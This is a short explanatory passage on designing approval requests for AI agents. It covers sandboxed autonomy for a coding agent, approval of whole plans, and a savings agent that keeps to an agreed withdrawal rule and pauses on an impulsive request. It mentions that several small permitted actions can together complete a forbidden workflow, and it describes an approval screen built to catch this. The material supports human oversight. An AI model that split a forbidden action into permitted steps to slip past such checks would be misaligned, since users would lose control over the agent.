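Fewer approval requests would help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting its coding agent act freely within a restricted environment cut these requests by 84 percent. Other systems ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. A savings agent could likewise make transfers within an agreed rule and ask only before breaking it. It would also need to watch for small withdrawals that together break the rule. The approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by linking each action to earlier ones and showing their combined consequences.

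Asking the user "Are you sure?" right after the June request would probably achieve little, because they would still be as upset as when they made it. The agent should state the $200 cost and ask whether the user's finances have changed. If they haven't, the agent should offer to make the withdrawal after a delay that the user agreed to in January.
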